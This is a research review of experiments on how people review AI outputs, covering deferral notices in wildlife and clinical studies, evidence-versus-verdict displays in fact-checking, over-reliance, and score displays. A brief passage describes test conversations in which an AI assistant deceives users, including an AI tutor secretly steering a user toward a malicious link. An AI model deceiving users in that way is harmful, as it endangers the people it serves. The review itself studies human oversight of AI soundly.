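On the ambiguous phrases, people were right 76% of the time with correct suggestions, 69% when the program abstained and 42% with wrong suggestions. Correct suggestions thus raised accuracy by 7 points and wrong ones lowered it by 27, so the program's suggestions would have to be right 79% of the time to be worth showing. This difference is hard to explain if people switched to the program's answer at the same rate whether it was right or wrong. Correct suggestions changed about 23% of the judgments they could have improved, and wrong ones changed about 39% of those they could have spoiled. The 7-point gain could be chance, so the true gap may be smaller. Papenmeier and colleagues leave the reason for the gap to future work.

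They also asked participants how the suggestions had influenced them. About half of those who saw suggestions on every phrase said the suggestions hadn't influenced them at all (47% of the group with correct suggestions and 56% of the group with wrong ones). An organisation that asks its reviewers whether the model's output sways them should not rely heavily on their answers.

### Why people and models err on the same cases

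When the Serengeti participants couldn't see the model's prediction, they were right on 66.3% of the pictures the model got right and 50.5% of those it got wrong. Their average ratings were also weakly correlated with the model's scores (0.27).

The most likely reason is that the same pictures are hard for both people and the model. A distant animal, one that blends into the grass or one with only a leg in the frame gives either of them little to go on. People are normally good at this task. Individual volunteers who had labelled the whole collection matched the consensus about 96% of the time. But by selecting pictures with doubtful scores, the system also selected pictures that people struggle to label.

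Errors in the answer key can have the same effect. The cameras often took three pictures in a row, and volunteers sometimes gave all three the same label. If the animal had walked off before the last one, a careful person and a good model would both call that picture empty, and the researchers would count both as wrong. Bondi and colleagues found only 3 such pictures in a random sample of 400 from the training data, but these errors could be more common among deferred pictures.

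Shared errors limit how much a model's prediction can help or mislead reviewers, because it can't change the answer of a reviewer who would have given the same one anyway. They also make escalation less worthwhile, because paying someone to review a picture gains little if they will be right only half the time.

A different rule for choosing cases can avoid much of this. Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, trained one model to recognise objects in distorted photographs and a second to predict whether a person would recognise them. Their system passed a picture to a person when the second model was more confident than the first. The pictures it passed on were hard for the recognition model but easier than average for people. People were right on about 84% of them, compared with 67.1% of pictures chosen at random. The recognition model would have been right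 on 60% of them.

### Whether the notice itself helps

Hemmer and colleagues also tested the effect of telling people that an AI had passed a case to them, in an experiment with 196 participants. One group learned that an AI would either label each picture itself or pass it to them, and saw a message saying so with each picture they received. A second group labelled pictures from the same selection without hearing about the AI. The informed group was right 84.5% of the time and the uninformed group 83.7%, a difference well within chance. Both groups felt more sure of their abilities than people who labelled random pictures, evidently because the selected pictures were easier and not because of the message.

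This contradicts the Serengeti result less clearly than it seems to. With roughly 65 people in each group, the true effect of the message could be anywhere from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 5, a range that easily includes a gain of 3.5.

The two experiments also differed in how many pictures carried the notice. In Hemmer and colleagues' informed group, it appeared on every picture that people had to label. In the Serengeti experiment it appeared on only half, and participants didn't know that the system had deferred the other half as well. They may have assumed that pictures without a notice were routine and put less effort into them. If so, some of the 3.5-point advantage came from that reduced effort, and the advantage could shrink in a queue where every case carries the notice. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. A direct test would compare a group that sees the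 notice on every deferred picture with a group that never sees it, using the same pictures for both.

Bondi and colleagues' belief that the notice made people concentrate harder is also conjecture. They did not analyse how long participants spent on each picture, and they recommend that later experiments collect timings. They also report overall accuracy without separating missed animals from false alarms, so the notice may simply have made people more or less inclined to answer "animal", in a way that happened to suit these pictures.

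They doubt that their result (the notice helped and the prediction did harm) will hold for other data, other uses of AI or people with more expertise. Two specialists who work with the Serengeti pictures took the same survey. The notice made both more accurate, but the displays affected them slightly differently from the other participants, and two people are too few to draw conclusions from.

### Clinicians and "the model defers to you"

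In *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (2025, later revised), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested a notice on 259 doctors, physician assistants and nurse practitioners from nine American states, nearly all of them in hospital medicine. The participants had to diagnose and treat patients with acute respiratory failure, a common emergency in which the lungs don't work well enough. The usual causes are pneumonia, treated with antibiotics; heart failure, treated with diuretics; and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), treated with steroids. Some patients have more than one of these, and some have none.

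The cases came from 45 real patients. Clinicians read the history, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray, rated how likely each of the three causes was, and chose treatments. At least four physicians had gone through each patient's full record to establish the correct diagnoses.

The study had three arms. Every clinician first assessed three patients without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each clinician to one of two versions of an AI tool for six more patients. One version always showed a score from 0 to 100 for each of the three causes. The other hid some of those scores and displayed "the model defers to you" in their place.

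The researchers chose by hand which of the model's 135 predictions to withhold. No hospital could do the same, because they relied on already knowing the correct diagnoses. They withheld 28 predictions, about 11% of which were right, because a real system would also hide some correct ones. Choosing by hand separates the effect of the notice from the quality of the mechanism that decides when to show it. The table gives results for only those 28 predictions.

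| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld, with notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Diagnostic accuracy | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Conditions missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Conditions wrongly diagnosed | 28% | 44% | 21% |

Wrong predictions clearly did harm, lowering treatment accuracy by 12 points and diagnostic accuracy by 10. Withholding them almost completely restored diagnostic accuracy, the outcome the researchers had planned the study around. Treatment accuracy recovered less than half of its loss, although the remaining gap of 7 points could be due to chance.

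Clinicians who saw the notice also made different errors than they had without AI. They gave about as many unneeded treatments but missed 42% of needed ones instead of 31%, an increase that is unlikely to be due to chance. On this measure, hiding a wrong prediction was no better than showing it. Missed diagnoses also rose, from 39% to 46%, but the evidence for that increase is weaker.

### How much the clinical result establishes

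Since the withheld predictions were wrong about nine times in ten, the 12-point drop is close to the full loss L from a wrong prediction. A real review queue would contain many more correct ones. The other 107 predictions, which were right 91% of the time, raised treatment accuracy from 76% to 81% in the group that saw everything. (Clinicians on their own did much better on these than the 62% they managed on the model's errors, so they too found the same cases hard as the model did.)

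If the gain and the loss are the same in both sets of predictions, these figures imply a gain of about 7 points when the model is right and a loss of about 14 when it is wrong. Showing a prediction is then better than having no AI if the model is right more than two thirds of the time. For diagnosis, the break-even accuracy is about 61%. Both thresholds are close to the 63% from the Serengeti pictures, although the tasks and the people had little in common.

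If a designer has already decided to send a notice, and the notice really lowers treatment accuracy by 7 points, showing the prediction would be better than withholding it whenever the model is right more than about a third of the time. Any calibrated model achieves that on a yes-or-no question. For diagnosis, where the notice lowered accuracy by only 1 point, the model would have to be right about 56% of the time. These estimates are rough, and the 7 points may be partly or wholly noise, but they show how much the argument for withholding the prediction depends on assuming that a notice is harmless.

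The comparison with no AI is weakened because clinicians always saw the three patients without AI first, so tiredness or practice could account for some of the difference. The comparison between the two AI groups is more reliable, because the researchers assigned clinicians to them at random and both groups saw their AI cases at the same stage. The group given the notice had fewer unneeded treatments than the other AI group (41% against 55%) and about the same number of missed ones (42% against 41%).

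The experiment also had no arm that hid predictions without a notice. Most clinicians who read "the model defers to you" beside one condition could see the model's scores for at least one other condition. The notice, those other scores or the combination might have caused the extra missed treatments.

### Why the two notices may have worked differently

In the photograph experiment, each picture had one question, and "AI model deferred" gave no hint of the answer. A clinician, however, might see a score of 85 for pneumonia, 20 for COPD and none for heart failure. The clinician could naturally assume that the model would have given a score for heart failure if it had found evidence of it. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians did take the notice as a sign that the condition was absent.

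To try to prevent this, the study required clinicians in the notice group to confirm, before seeing the tool, that a deferral could mean the model leaned either way and that they should make their own assessment. Someone who confirms this may still not apply it to a patient ten minutes later. The diagnoses fit the explanation fairly well, since a clinician who leans towards "absent" should miss more conditions and wrongly diagnose fewer, and both happened. The treatment decisions fit it less well, because clinicians missed more needed treatments without giving fewer unneeded ones.

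They also suggest that visible scores make the scored conditions easier to think of. A clinician who has just read a high score for pneumonia has a ready explanation for the patient's breathlessness and may look less hard for another. This could not have happened with the photographs. Hiding all three scores at once could test this idea, because reviewers would still see the notice but not the competing suggestions.

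Their third suggestion is that the notice may have made cases seem harder and so pushed clinicians from quick, intuitive judgment into slower analysis. Some research associates slower analysis with more diagnostic errors, although Bondi and colleagues credit much the same reaction with making people more accurate. They had expected clinicians to take the notice as a sign of difficulty, and the ratings moved in that direction. On a scale from 1 to 4, average difficulty was 1.17 without AI, 1.20 with all predictions and 1.27 with the notice.

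Both could be right. Looking longer may help a reviewer spot an ear in the grass in a photograph, but it may also turn up reasons in a patient's file to doubt a sound first impression. Neither experiment shows that people who thought harder did better or worse. The clinical study recorded only the time for the whole survey, with a median of 20 minutes in the notice group and 19 in the other. The study did find a small rise in perceived difficulty, but the effect of that rise on errors is a guess, as are the first two explanations.

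The notice may affect reviewers less if they have used similar tools. In an exploratory analysis, Jabbour and colleagues compared the 78 clinicians who said they had used a decision support tool in their practice with the 181 who had not. Missed treatments rose from 30% with no AI to 43% with the notice among those without experience, but only from 35% to 37% among those with it. Perhaps people who have worked with such tools know that a missing score means nothing.

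However, the experienced users were also older (a median age of 38 against 34), more often men and more often doctors. Profession probably doesn't explain the gap, since missed treatments rose by 11 points among doctors and 10 among physician assistants and nurse practitioners. Age might explain it, or whatever leads some clinicians to take up these tools. The researchers did not test the gap for statistical significance, and the margins of error are wide enough that there may be no gap at all.

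### The reason given for the notice

Reviewers usually have some idea why a model leaves cases to them, and this may affect what they infer from the notice, such as whether the model is more reliable when it does answer. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 599 people. Participants rated answers from a chatbot that refused some questions as no more accurate than answers from one that never refused. They also found false answers more satisfying than refusals, even though they recognised that the false answers were less accurate than true ones. Giving a reason, such as a lack of relevant information, made refusals more acceptable when they were rare but not when they were frequent.

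These were general questions, and the chatbot's users wanted answers from it. A reviewer has to make a decision even if the model gives no answer. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) studied a situation closer to the reviewer's in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, in which 455 people each made eight decisions about personal finance. About half worked with an AI that advised on every decision. The others read that their AI would advise when its input was likely to be useful, and on two of the first six decisions they saw "No advice available". The researchers had picked those two at random, so the message carried no information about the question, and any meaning it had for participants came from the instructions.

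Both groups received advice on the last two decisions. People who rated their own financial skills highly accepted 53.3% of recommendations in the group that had seen the AI abstain and 38.2% in the group that had received advice every time. Among everyone else, the figures were 68.1% and 73.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. Before the first abstention, the self-rated experts in the two groups had accepted advice about equally often. Their acceptance then fell in the group that always got advice but held steady in the group that saw the AI abstain.

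Wolczynski and colleagues think that constant advice tires confident people because they have to reconcile each recommendation with their own opinion. The self-rated experts reported about 20% less mental burden when the AI sometimes abstained, but in the researchers' analysis the lower burden accounted for only about 2 of the 15 points. The difference may also have arisen because the comparison group's advice was more irritating. In place of the two abstentions, the comparison group received recommendations for a particular good option, even if the participant had already picked an equally good one. The researchers looked for signs that disagreement had put people off and found none.

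All the advice in this experiment was sound, so accepting more of it could only help. Fraud analysts who see notices on some payments and scores on others might also become more willing to follow the scores. Whether that helped would depend on how often the scores were right.

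## Fact-checking AI answers: evidence, verdict or confidence

When a model has low confidence in its answer and hands the case to a person, it may already have found relevant passages on the web. The system's designer can show the reviewer those passages and hide the answer. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind with people who checked whether sentences written by a chatbot were true.

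The 1,918 sentences came from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot, then called Bard, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. In a typical example, a user asks why some lakes are green, the chatbot mentions phosphorus and nitrogen, and the rater checks the sentence "These elements act as fertilizers for algae." Three trained fact-checkers had already judged each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers took the majority's label as the correct answer.

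### Which sentences went to people

The researchers trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a language model from 2024, to do the same job in steps. It split a sentence into separate factual claims, searched the web, picked out word-for-word quotes, explained what they implied for each claim, and gave a verdict on the whole sentence. (The verdict is the model's recommendation, in the terms used so far.)

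To measure the model's confidence, they ran the model 50 times on every sentence and threw out the runs with formatting errors, which left about 33. The most common verdict became the model's answer, and the share of runs that gave that verdict became the confidence. If 20 of 33 runs ended in "accurate", the answer was "accurate" with a confidence of 0.61. With only two possible verdicts, the confidence could not fall below 0.5. The confidence matched the model's accuracy fairly well.

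Over all 1,918 sentences, the model was right 87.7% of the time. Unassisted people recruited through Prolific were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% when about five of them voted on each sentence. But people did better than the model on the sentences where its confidence was lowest, so the researchers kept the model's answer when its confidence was above 0.62 and used the vote for the other 280 sentences. On those 280, the vote was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the model.

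The combination was right on 89.3% of all sentences, 1.6 points more than the model alone. The gain was small because people decided only 15% of the sentences. The researchers chose 0.62 because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain might be a little smaller on new ones.

### What the ten groups saw

In a second wave, Jain and colleagues compared ten groups of raters and gave each group a different display. All the raters could also search the web.

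| Group | Search results | Selected quotes | Reasoning | Verdict | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | | | | | |
| Search results | yes | | | | |
| Evidence | yes | yes | | | |
| Reasoning | yes | yes | yes | | |
| Reasoning with confidence | yes | yes | yes | | yes |
| Verdict | | | | yes | |
| Verdict with confidence | | | | yes | yes |
| Full output without confidence | yes | yes | yes | yes | |
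| Full output | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Two opposed arguments | yes, twice | yes, twice | yes, twice | one for each side | |

The search results were the model's queries with the links and snippets they returned. The evidence display added a numbered list of the quotes the model had picked out, usually a couple of sentences each. The reasoning was a list of the claims in the sentence with an explanation of whether each was accurate, so a rater could often guess the verdict from it. Confidence appeared as a word and a rounded percentage. For the opposed arguments, the researchers showed one run of the model that ended in "accurate" and one that ended in "inaccurate".

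All the assisted groups read warnings that the model could be wrong. They also read tutorial instructions to use the model's information only as far as they thought it valid.

### Evidence helped without misleading

The study contains three figures for unassisted accuracy on the 280 sentences. The 71.3% comes from the votes in the first wave. In the second wave, each sentence had too few ratings for voting to help, so the researchers scored ratings individually, and 67.3% of the unassisted ratings were correct. (A chart caption gives 69.3%, but 67.3% fits the other results for that group.) In a third wave, with more practised raters, 74.1% of the unassisted ratings were correct. The effect of a display is the difference in accuracy between the group that saw it and the unassisted group in the same wave.

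In the second wave, only the evidence display was clearly better than no assistance. Raters who saw it were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 67.3% for raters with no assistance. Accuracy was 68.7% with search results alone and 64.9% with the two opposed arguments, neither reliably different from no assistance. The six displays with reasoning or a verdict all did slightly better than no assistance, but the differences could be due to chance.

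Large effects in opposite directions offset each other in the averages. The table groups the sentences by whether the model's verdict was right, even for raters who never saw that verdict.

| Display | All 280 sentences | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Full output without confidence | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

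(The 45% is calculated from the other two figures in its row.) Raters who saw the full output gained the most when the model was right, but they over-relied on it and did much worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong. Showing only the evidence helped about half as much when the model was right and did no harm when it was wrong.

Jain and colleagues also found over-reliance when they displayed only the verdict and a confidence figure. When they displayed the verdict alone, the loss on cases the model got wrong was small enough to be chance. Converted to percentages, the estimated loss was roughly 9 points for the verdict with confidence, and between 4 and 8 points for the verdict alone and the two displays of reasoning without a verdict. These estimates are too close together and too uncertain to rank the displays or to show that the confidence figure caused the loss.

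The raters were fairly good at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones. When they saw the model's full output except its confidence, they avoided about half of the mistakes they would otherwise have made on cases the model got right (14.7 of 28.7 points). On cases it got wrong, they lost about a quarter of the answers they would otherwise have got right (16.5 of 61.5). In the wildlife experiment, those two rates were equal. The raters here had quotes and links to check, while people in the wildlife experiment had only the photograph and the model's output.

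### Why quotes can help when the verdict is wrong

A model can find the right passage and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Jain and colleagues suggest that some of the quotes behind wrong verdicts were valid and useful, and that raters interpreted them better than the model had. This is a guess, because they did not check the individual steps of the model's work.

The model's choice of quotes seems to matter, since search results alone barely helped. But a model that has misunderstood a sentence may also pick misleading quotes. The researchers displayed a run that had reached the model's majority verdict, so the evidence group saw material that had led the model to that answer.

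Showing raters an argument for each side avoids favouring either one. Raters who saw both arguments did not over-rely on the model, but they did no better when it was right. The model had not been trained to argue both sides, and the display had twice as much text as the next longest, so many raters may have ignored it. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result with 80 online workers. Seeing arguments for and against a claim reduced their over-reliance on AI explanations, but they did not do significantly better than people who used a search engine.

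### How strong the result is

The evidence display's 6-point gain was one of nine comparisons with the unassisted group. If evidence had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise about 2.3% of the time (p = 0.023). With nine independent comparisons and no real effects, at least one would have a p-value this low almost 19% of the time. Among the other displays, evidence was significantly better only than the verdict with confidence and the two opposed arguments.

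In a further experiment, raters earned a bonus if at least 80% of their ratings were right. Raters shown evidence again did better than unassisted raters, with 72.4% accuracy against 68.9%, but this gain was smaller and could be due to chance. People still over-relied on the full output despite the bonus. The results therefore support the finding of over-reliance more strongly than the finding that evidence raises overall accuracy.

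Raters spent longer on each sentence with every kind of assistance than without it, and search results slowed them most. Some of the benefit of evidence may have come from the extra time they spent reading.

### When a verdict would be worth adding

The break-even calculation can also compare two displays. Adding the reasoning and verdict to the evidence helped raters by 6.7 points when the model was right and hurt them by about 19 points when it was wrong. It is worthwhile only if the model is right on more than about 74% of the cases people see (19/(6.7 + 19)).

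At that level, though, there is little reason to involve people. If the model were right 76% of the time, raters with the full output would also be right about 76% of the time (0.76 × 86 + 0.24 × 45), and above that the model would do better alone. The full output would therefore be the best choice only if the model's accuracy were between about 74% and 76%. Below that range, evidence is better. This assumes that easier sentences wouldn't change raters' accuracy on the model's right answers or on its wrong ones, which is unlikely to be exactly true.

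Jain and colleagues tried something similar in the third wave, with combinations that used evidence for low-confidence sentences, the full output for medium-confidence ones and the model alone for the rest. None did better than a single display for every sentence that went to people. They think this is because the model outperformed assisted raters on the sentences where the full output might have helped.

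### Passages against explanations

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, compared evidence with explanations on a simpler task and found larger effects. Their 162 participants checked details that an AI had supposedly extracted from news articles about endangered animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. About 30% of the details were wrong because the researchers had asked the model for plausible but incorrect answers and mixed these in. One group had the whole article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and a third had a language model's explanation of the answer.

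| | Whole article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per answer | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Correct answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers caught | 74% | 81% | 40% |

The last two rows are calculated from the published averages. The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, but people shown explanations caught about half the share of errors that people shown paragraphs did. They made up for this by accepting nearly all the correct answers, which were the majority.

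An escalated queue would contain more errors. If 40% of the answers were wrong, as in Jain and colleagues' 280 sentences, the same rates would give about 83% accuracy with paragraphs and 75% with explanations. Explanations would give higher accuracy than paragraphs only if the model were right more than about 74% of the time. This threshold matches the figure from the DeepMind data, but probably by coincidence, since the tasks and models were different.

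The experiment's design put explanations at a disadvantage. The researchers told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, but told participants that "a different AI" would explain whether it thought the answer was correct. Participants who believed this had good reason to accept a confident explanation. A model free to disagree would presumably have misled people less. Showing only three paragraphs also had a drawback, because they can leave out part of what a summary covers. People who saw them rejected more correct answers than people who had the whole article.

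Explanations don't always add to over-reliance. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people an AI's verdict on a series of claims, with a certainty percentage and two source documents they could open. Two of the three groups also saw an explanation. When the verdict was wrong, people chose to use it 35.5% of the time without an explanation, 39.5% with one kind of explanation and 32.1% with the other. These differences could be due to chance.

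Easy access to the sources may have protected them. But people with explanations also read less. In the two groups that got explanations, 55% and 57% opened all the documents, compared with 83% of the group without them. All three groups saw the verdict, so we can't tell from this experiment what hiding it would have done. Participants could also reply "do more research" without penalty, which a reviewer with a queue to clear usually can't. In the DeepMind experiment, the quotes were on the same screen as the verdict, and people still followed the verdict when it was wrong.

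### What happened when raters had practice

After the second wave, Jain and colleagues repeated the evidence condition with more ratings per sentence so that they could use votes again. Combining these raters' answers with the model's own answers on the sentences it was confident about gave 91.3% accuracy, compared with 89.3% when the model was combined with unassisted people and 87.7% for the model alone.

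The last two figures differ in more than the display. The 89.3% is based on votes from the first wave, while the repeat was open to everyone who had taken part before. Some of the 2-point improvement could therefore have come from experience with the task.

In the third wave, the researchers made the comparison fairer by running an unassisted group and three assisted groups under the same conditions, with raters drawn from the whole pool.

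| Third-wave group | Accuracy of model and people combined |
|---|---|
| No assistance | 90.3% |
| Evidence | 90.5% |
| Full output without confidence | 89.3% |
| Full output | 88.9% |

The difference between showing evidence and giving no assistance is about four of the 1,918 sentences. Unassisted raters' individual accuracy on the 280 hard sentences had risen from 67.3% in the second wave to 74.1%. Showing the full output lowered this accuracy to 70.0%, a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance.

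A practised rater may already find the passages that the model would have picked out. In Amin and colleagues' terms, practice increases the overlap between the person's information and the model's, so the evidence adds less. The verdict also becomes riskier for raters who sometimes follow it. The model was still right on 60.5% of these sentences, but it now trailed an individual rater by almost 14 points, up from about 7.

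Practice may not be the whole explanation. The people who came back may have been better at the task, or more motivated, than those who didn't, and some had worked on fact-checking for other teams. A cleaner test would follow the same raters from their first day and randomly assign each one to a display. Until then, a company that tests a display on new staff should test it again when they have more experience.

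### When reviewers are weaker than the model

In all three waves, people were better than the model on the sentences it escalated. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, studied a harder situation, in which the model beat a vote of ordinary online workers by 19 points on average. Rishub Jain, a joint lead author on the DeepMind study, directed the project. The model was GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, and the 1,886 questions came from nine collections, including science questions, puzzles, fact lookups, long stories, and conversations in which an AI assistant might be deceiving someone.

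The researchers took the questions in each collection on which the model was least confident. A new group answered them after seeing the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. The results below are for 122 of these questions.

| | Unassisted people | People with two suggestions | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual answers | 28.4% | 38.3% | 37.7% |
| Majority vote | 35.2% | 38.5% | 37.7% |
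| Individual answers, model right | 43.5% | 60.9% | |
| Individual answers, model wrong | 19.3% | 24.6% | |

The model's figure is the same in both rows because it always comes from a vote among 20 of its own answers. Individual accuracy rose by almost 10 points. Most of this came from questions the model got right, where people gained 17.4 points. The 5.3-point gain on the other questions could be due to chance. In majority votes, the suggestions raised the number of correct answers only from 43 to 47, and the model alone got 46.

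People adopted a suggestion 77% of the time when the model's main answer was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, but it doesn't meet the definition used here, because people did no worse on the questions the model got wrong than they had alone. Their accuracy on those questions had little room to fall, since they got fewer than one in five right without help. When the model was wrong and people rejected its suggestion, they were still right only 28.9% of the time.

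The rule from the wildlife experiment predicts a gain here, because the model was about 9 points more accurate than an unassisted individual. Someone who copied the model's main answer would have scored 37.7%, so reading and considering two suggestions added less than a point. An organisation could get nearly the same accuracy by accepting the model's answer and not paying a reviewer.

Results on two of the collections fit this explanation, although the numbers are small. On questions about long stories, the model was right 62.5% of the time and unassisted individuals 35.4%. Suggestions raised people's accuracy to 54.2%, often by pointing them to the relevant part of the text. On 20 fact lookups, the task closest to Jain and colleagues', an unassisted vote got 9 right and the model 6. With suggestions, the vote also got 6. (Individual answers to the same questions improved slightly, so the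 drop may be noise.)

Xu and colleagues did not test evidence without a verdict, so their results do not contradict the DeepMind finding, though they do limit where it applies. Hiding the verdict protects a reviewer's own judgment, which is worthwhile only if that judgment is better than the model's on at least some cases in the queue. People may also need some skill to turn quotes into a correct answer, and nobody has tested whether reviewers as weak as those in this study would benefit from quotes alone.

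Weaker reviewers can know things the model doesn't. If someone could always choose correctly between the model's answer and an unassisted vote, 53.3% of the 122 answers would be right, compared with 37.7% for the model alone. Choosing correctly is difficult, and the best of the researchers' threshold rules, which used both people's and the model's confidence, got 51 questions right when people had worked unassisted and 50 when they had seen suggestions. So combining a blind vote with the model's answer afterwards worked about as well as showing people the suggestions first.

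Combining people and the model raised accuracy on the full test set of 952 questions from 68.9% to 69.3%, or about four questions. The experiment was far too small to tell whether a gain of that size was real. On the conversations with possibly deceptive assistants, the model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance, so it could not be used to identify the cases where a person would help.

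The participants were ordinary online workers, and a chemist might well beat the model on chemistry questions. They were also allowed to use the internet and other AI tools, so some people in the unassisted group may have consulted a model anyway. Newer models than those in either study would probably get more of the questions right, making it even harder to find reviewers who can improve on them.

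Xu and colleagues also tried dividing each question into smaller ones. The model answered those it was confident about, people answered the rest, and the model assembled the final answer. This worked well for fact lookups that needed several steps, getting 11 of the 20 right, but the method failed on all 17 conversations with possible deception. In one, an AI tutor was secretly trying to get a user to click a malicious link, and the model divided the problem into ten questions about gardening, with none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

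## An experiment in which showing the score was best, but by little

A company cannot try every possible display on its reviewers. It could show the score on all escalated cases or only some, round it, or group it into two or ten categories, and each choice might need a different review band. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, propose measuring how accurate people are at each score when they can see it, and using that one curve to predict how well other displays would work. They tested their predictions on 2,000 people.

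Agarwal and Moehring also worked on the chest X-ray experiment, in which seeing an uncertain score made radiologists less accurate. In the new experiment, whose latest write-up dates from August 2026, showing the scores did no measurable harm, but it hardly helped on the cases the model was unsure about.

### Accuracy as a function of the score

The curve is called V(x). It gives the probability that a person classifies a case correctly after seeing a calibrated score of x.

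Suppose a fraud analyst's own checks point to the right answer 70% of the time, for honest and fraudulent payments alike, and are independent of the score. Her evidence is then worth 7 to 3. If the score is between 0.3 and 0.7, her evidence outweighs it, so she follows the evidence and is right 70% of the time. Outside that range, she does better to follow the score. For an analyst who combines the two correctly,

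V(x) = max(0.7, x, 1 − x)

Accuracy stays at 70% for scores from 0.3 to 0.7 and rises linearly on both sides, to 100% at the lowest and highest scores.

Now suppose her queue contains equal numbers of payments scored 0.1 and 0.9. If she sees the scores, she is right 90% of the time. If she knows only that half the queue is fraudulent, she has to treat every payment as if it scored 0.5, and she is right V(0.5) = 70% of the time, which is 20 percentage points lower. If the scores are instead 0.4 and 0.6, she is right 70% of the time with or without seeing them.

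In general, exact scores work at least as well as any blurred version of them if V is convex, which means that a straight line joining any two points on the curve never passes below it. For two equally common scores, the height of the line's midpoint is the reviewer's average accuracy when she sees the exact scores. The height of the curve at the same place is her accuracy when she knows only their average. If V is convex, the first is never lower than the second. Where V is straight, the two are equal, so blurring the scores does not reduce her accuracy.

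The same graph shows which cases the system should decide alone. They are the ones where V(x) is below max(x, 1 − x), the system's own accuracy at a score of x. The rest should go to people. The system's accuracy falls from 100% at a score of 0 to 50% at 0.5, then rises again. An ideal reviewer would never do worse than this, because she could always copy the model, but real reviewers can. If analysts who see a score of 0.9 override it so often that they are right only 80% of the time, the shop would gain 10 percentage points of accuracy on those payments by declining them automatically.

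### Curves that favour hiding scores

V may not be convex if seeing a score affects how hard reviewers work. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua models a reviewer who can always find the right answer by checking, but checks only when the risk of a mistake justifies the effort. Suppose she checks when the score is between 0.25 and 0.75 and otherwise accepts the model's answer. In a queue with equal numbers of cases scored 0.2 and 0.8, she accepts the model's answer every time if she sees the scores, and is right 80% of the time. If she can't see them, she puts the probability at 0.5 for every case, so she checks them all and makes no mistakes.

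Her curve is high in the middle and drops where she stops checking. With a curve like that, a designer should show only scores close to 0 or 1 and hide moderate ones, which are confident enough that she stops checking but not reliable enough to replace her checks.

Dell'Acqua found some support for this among 181 professional recruiters, who each judged the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants. Recruiters who knew they had a high-quality AI spent less time on the applications and were less accurate than those who knew they had a lower-quality one. The experiment varied the AI's quality and did not hide a given model's scores, so it supports the idea only indirectly.

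Blurring extreme scores may help if people respond less to each change in the score as it approaches 0 or 1. Imagine that reviewers are right on 80% of cases when they see a score of 0.8, 88% at 0.9 and 90% at 1.0. If equal numbers of cases score 0.8 and 1.0, showing exact scores gives an average accuracy of 85%. Telling reviewers only that each case has a 90% chance of being a yes gives 88%. But the model alone would be right on 90% of these cases, so blurring is useful only if a person has to make the decision.

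### The assumption behind the method

All this assumes that what reviewers see affects their accuracy only through the probability it conveys. If so, showing them "70%" should work exactly as well as telling them the score is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9. The words "probably true" should also work as well as a number that conveys the same probability.

This holds even if reviewers are irrational, for example if they give the score too little weight or work less hard when it is near 0 or 1, as long as their response depends only on the probability. That last condition usually fails when the reviewer and the model share evidence. In the extreme case, where they have exactly the same evidence, a reviewer who sees a score of 0.5 is right half the time, because she has nothing further to go on. If the designer instead hides the scores on a mixture of cases scored 0 and 1 that also averages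 0.5, she gets every case right, because she has the evidence that produced each score.

The assumption fit the earlier experiment poorly because the radiologists and the AI looked at the same X-rays. In the new experiment, people's unaided judgments correlated only weakly with the model's scores (0.20 among false statements and 0.13 among true ones).

Agarwal and colleagues always gave people a number, so we can't tell from their results whether a notice such as "the model defers to you" affects reviewers in ways that a probability would not.

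### Two rounds of fact-checking

Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia pages were true. The statements came from a database of 41,969, of which 65.4% were true. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024, scored the statements without internet access. The researchers asked it "True or False" about each statement and compared the probabilities it gave to "True" and "False" as the next word. They then adjusted the scores to match the share of true statements at each score level.

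Participants could search the web, and each statement had a link to a Google search. They used a slider to give the probability that the statement was true, and anything above 50% counted as a verdict of "true". They then learned the right answer. They earned 35 cents for each correct verdict, and more accurate probabilities improved their chance of winning a $20 lottery. The researchers told them that the AI's scores were calibrated, and tested whether they had understood this.

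In the first round, in July 2024, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and always saw the score. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have got by copying the model. But accuracy varied a lot with the score.

| Score on the screen | People who see it | Model alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 73% | 76% |
| 0.33 | 67% | 67% |
| 0.50 | 62% | 50% |
| 0.57 | 64% | 57% |
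| 0.69 | 69% | 69% |
| 0.81 | 79% | 81% |

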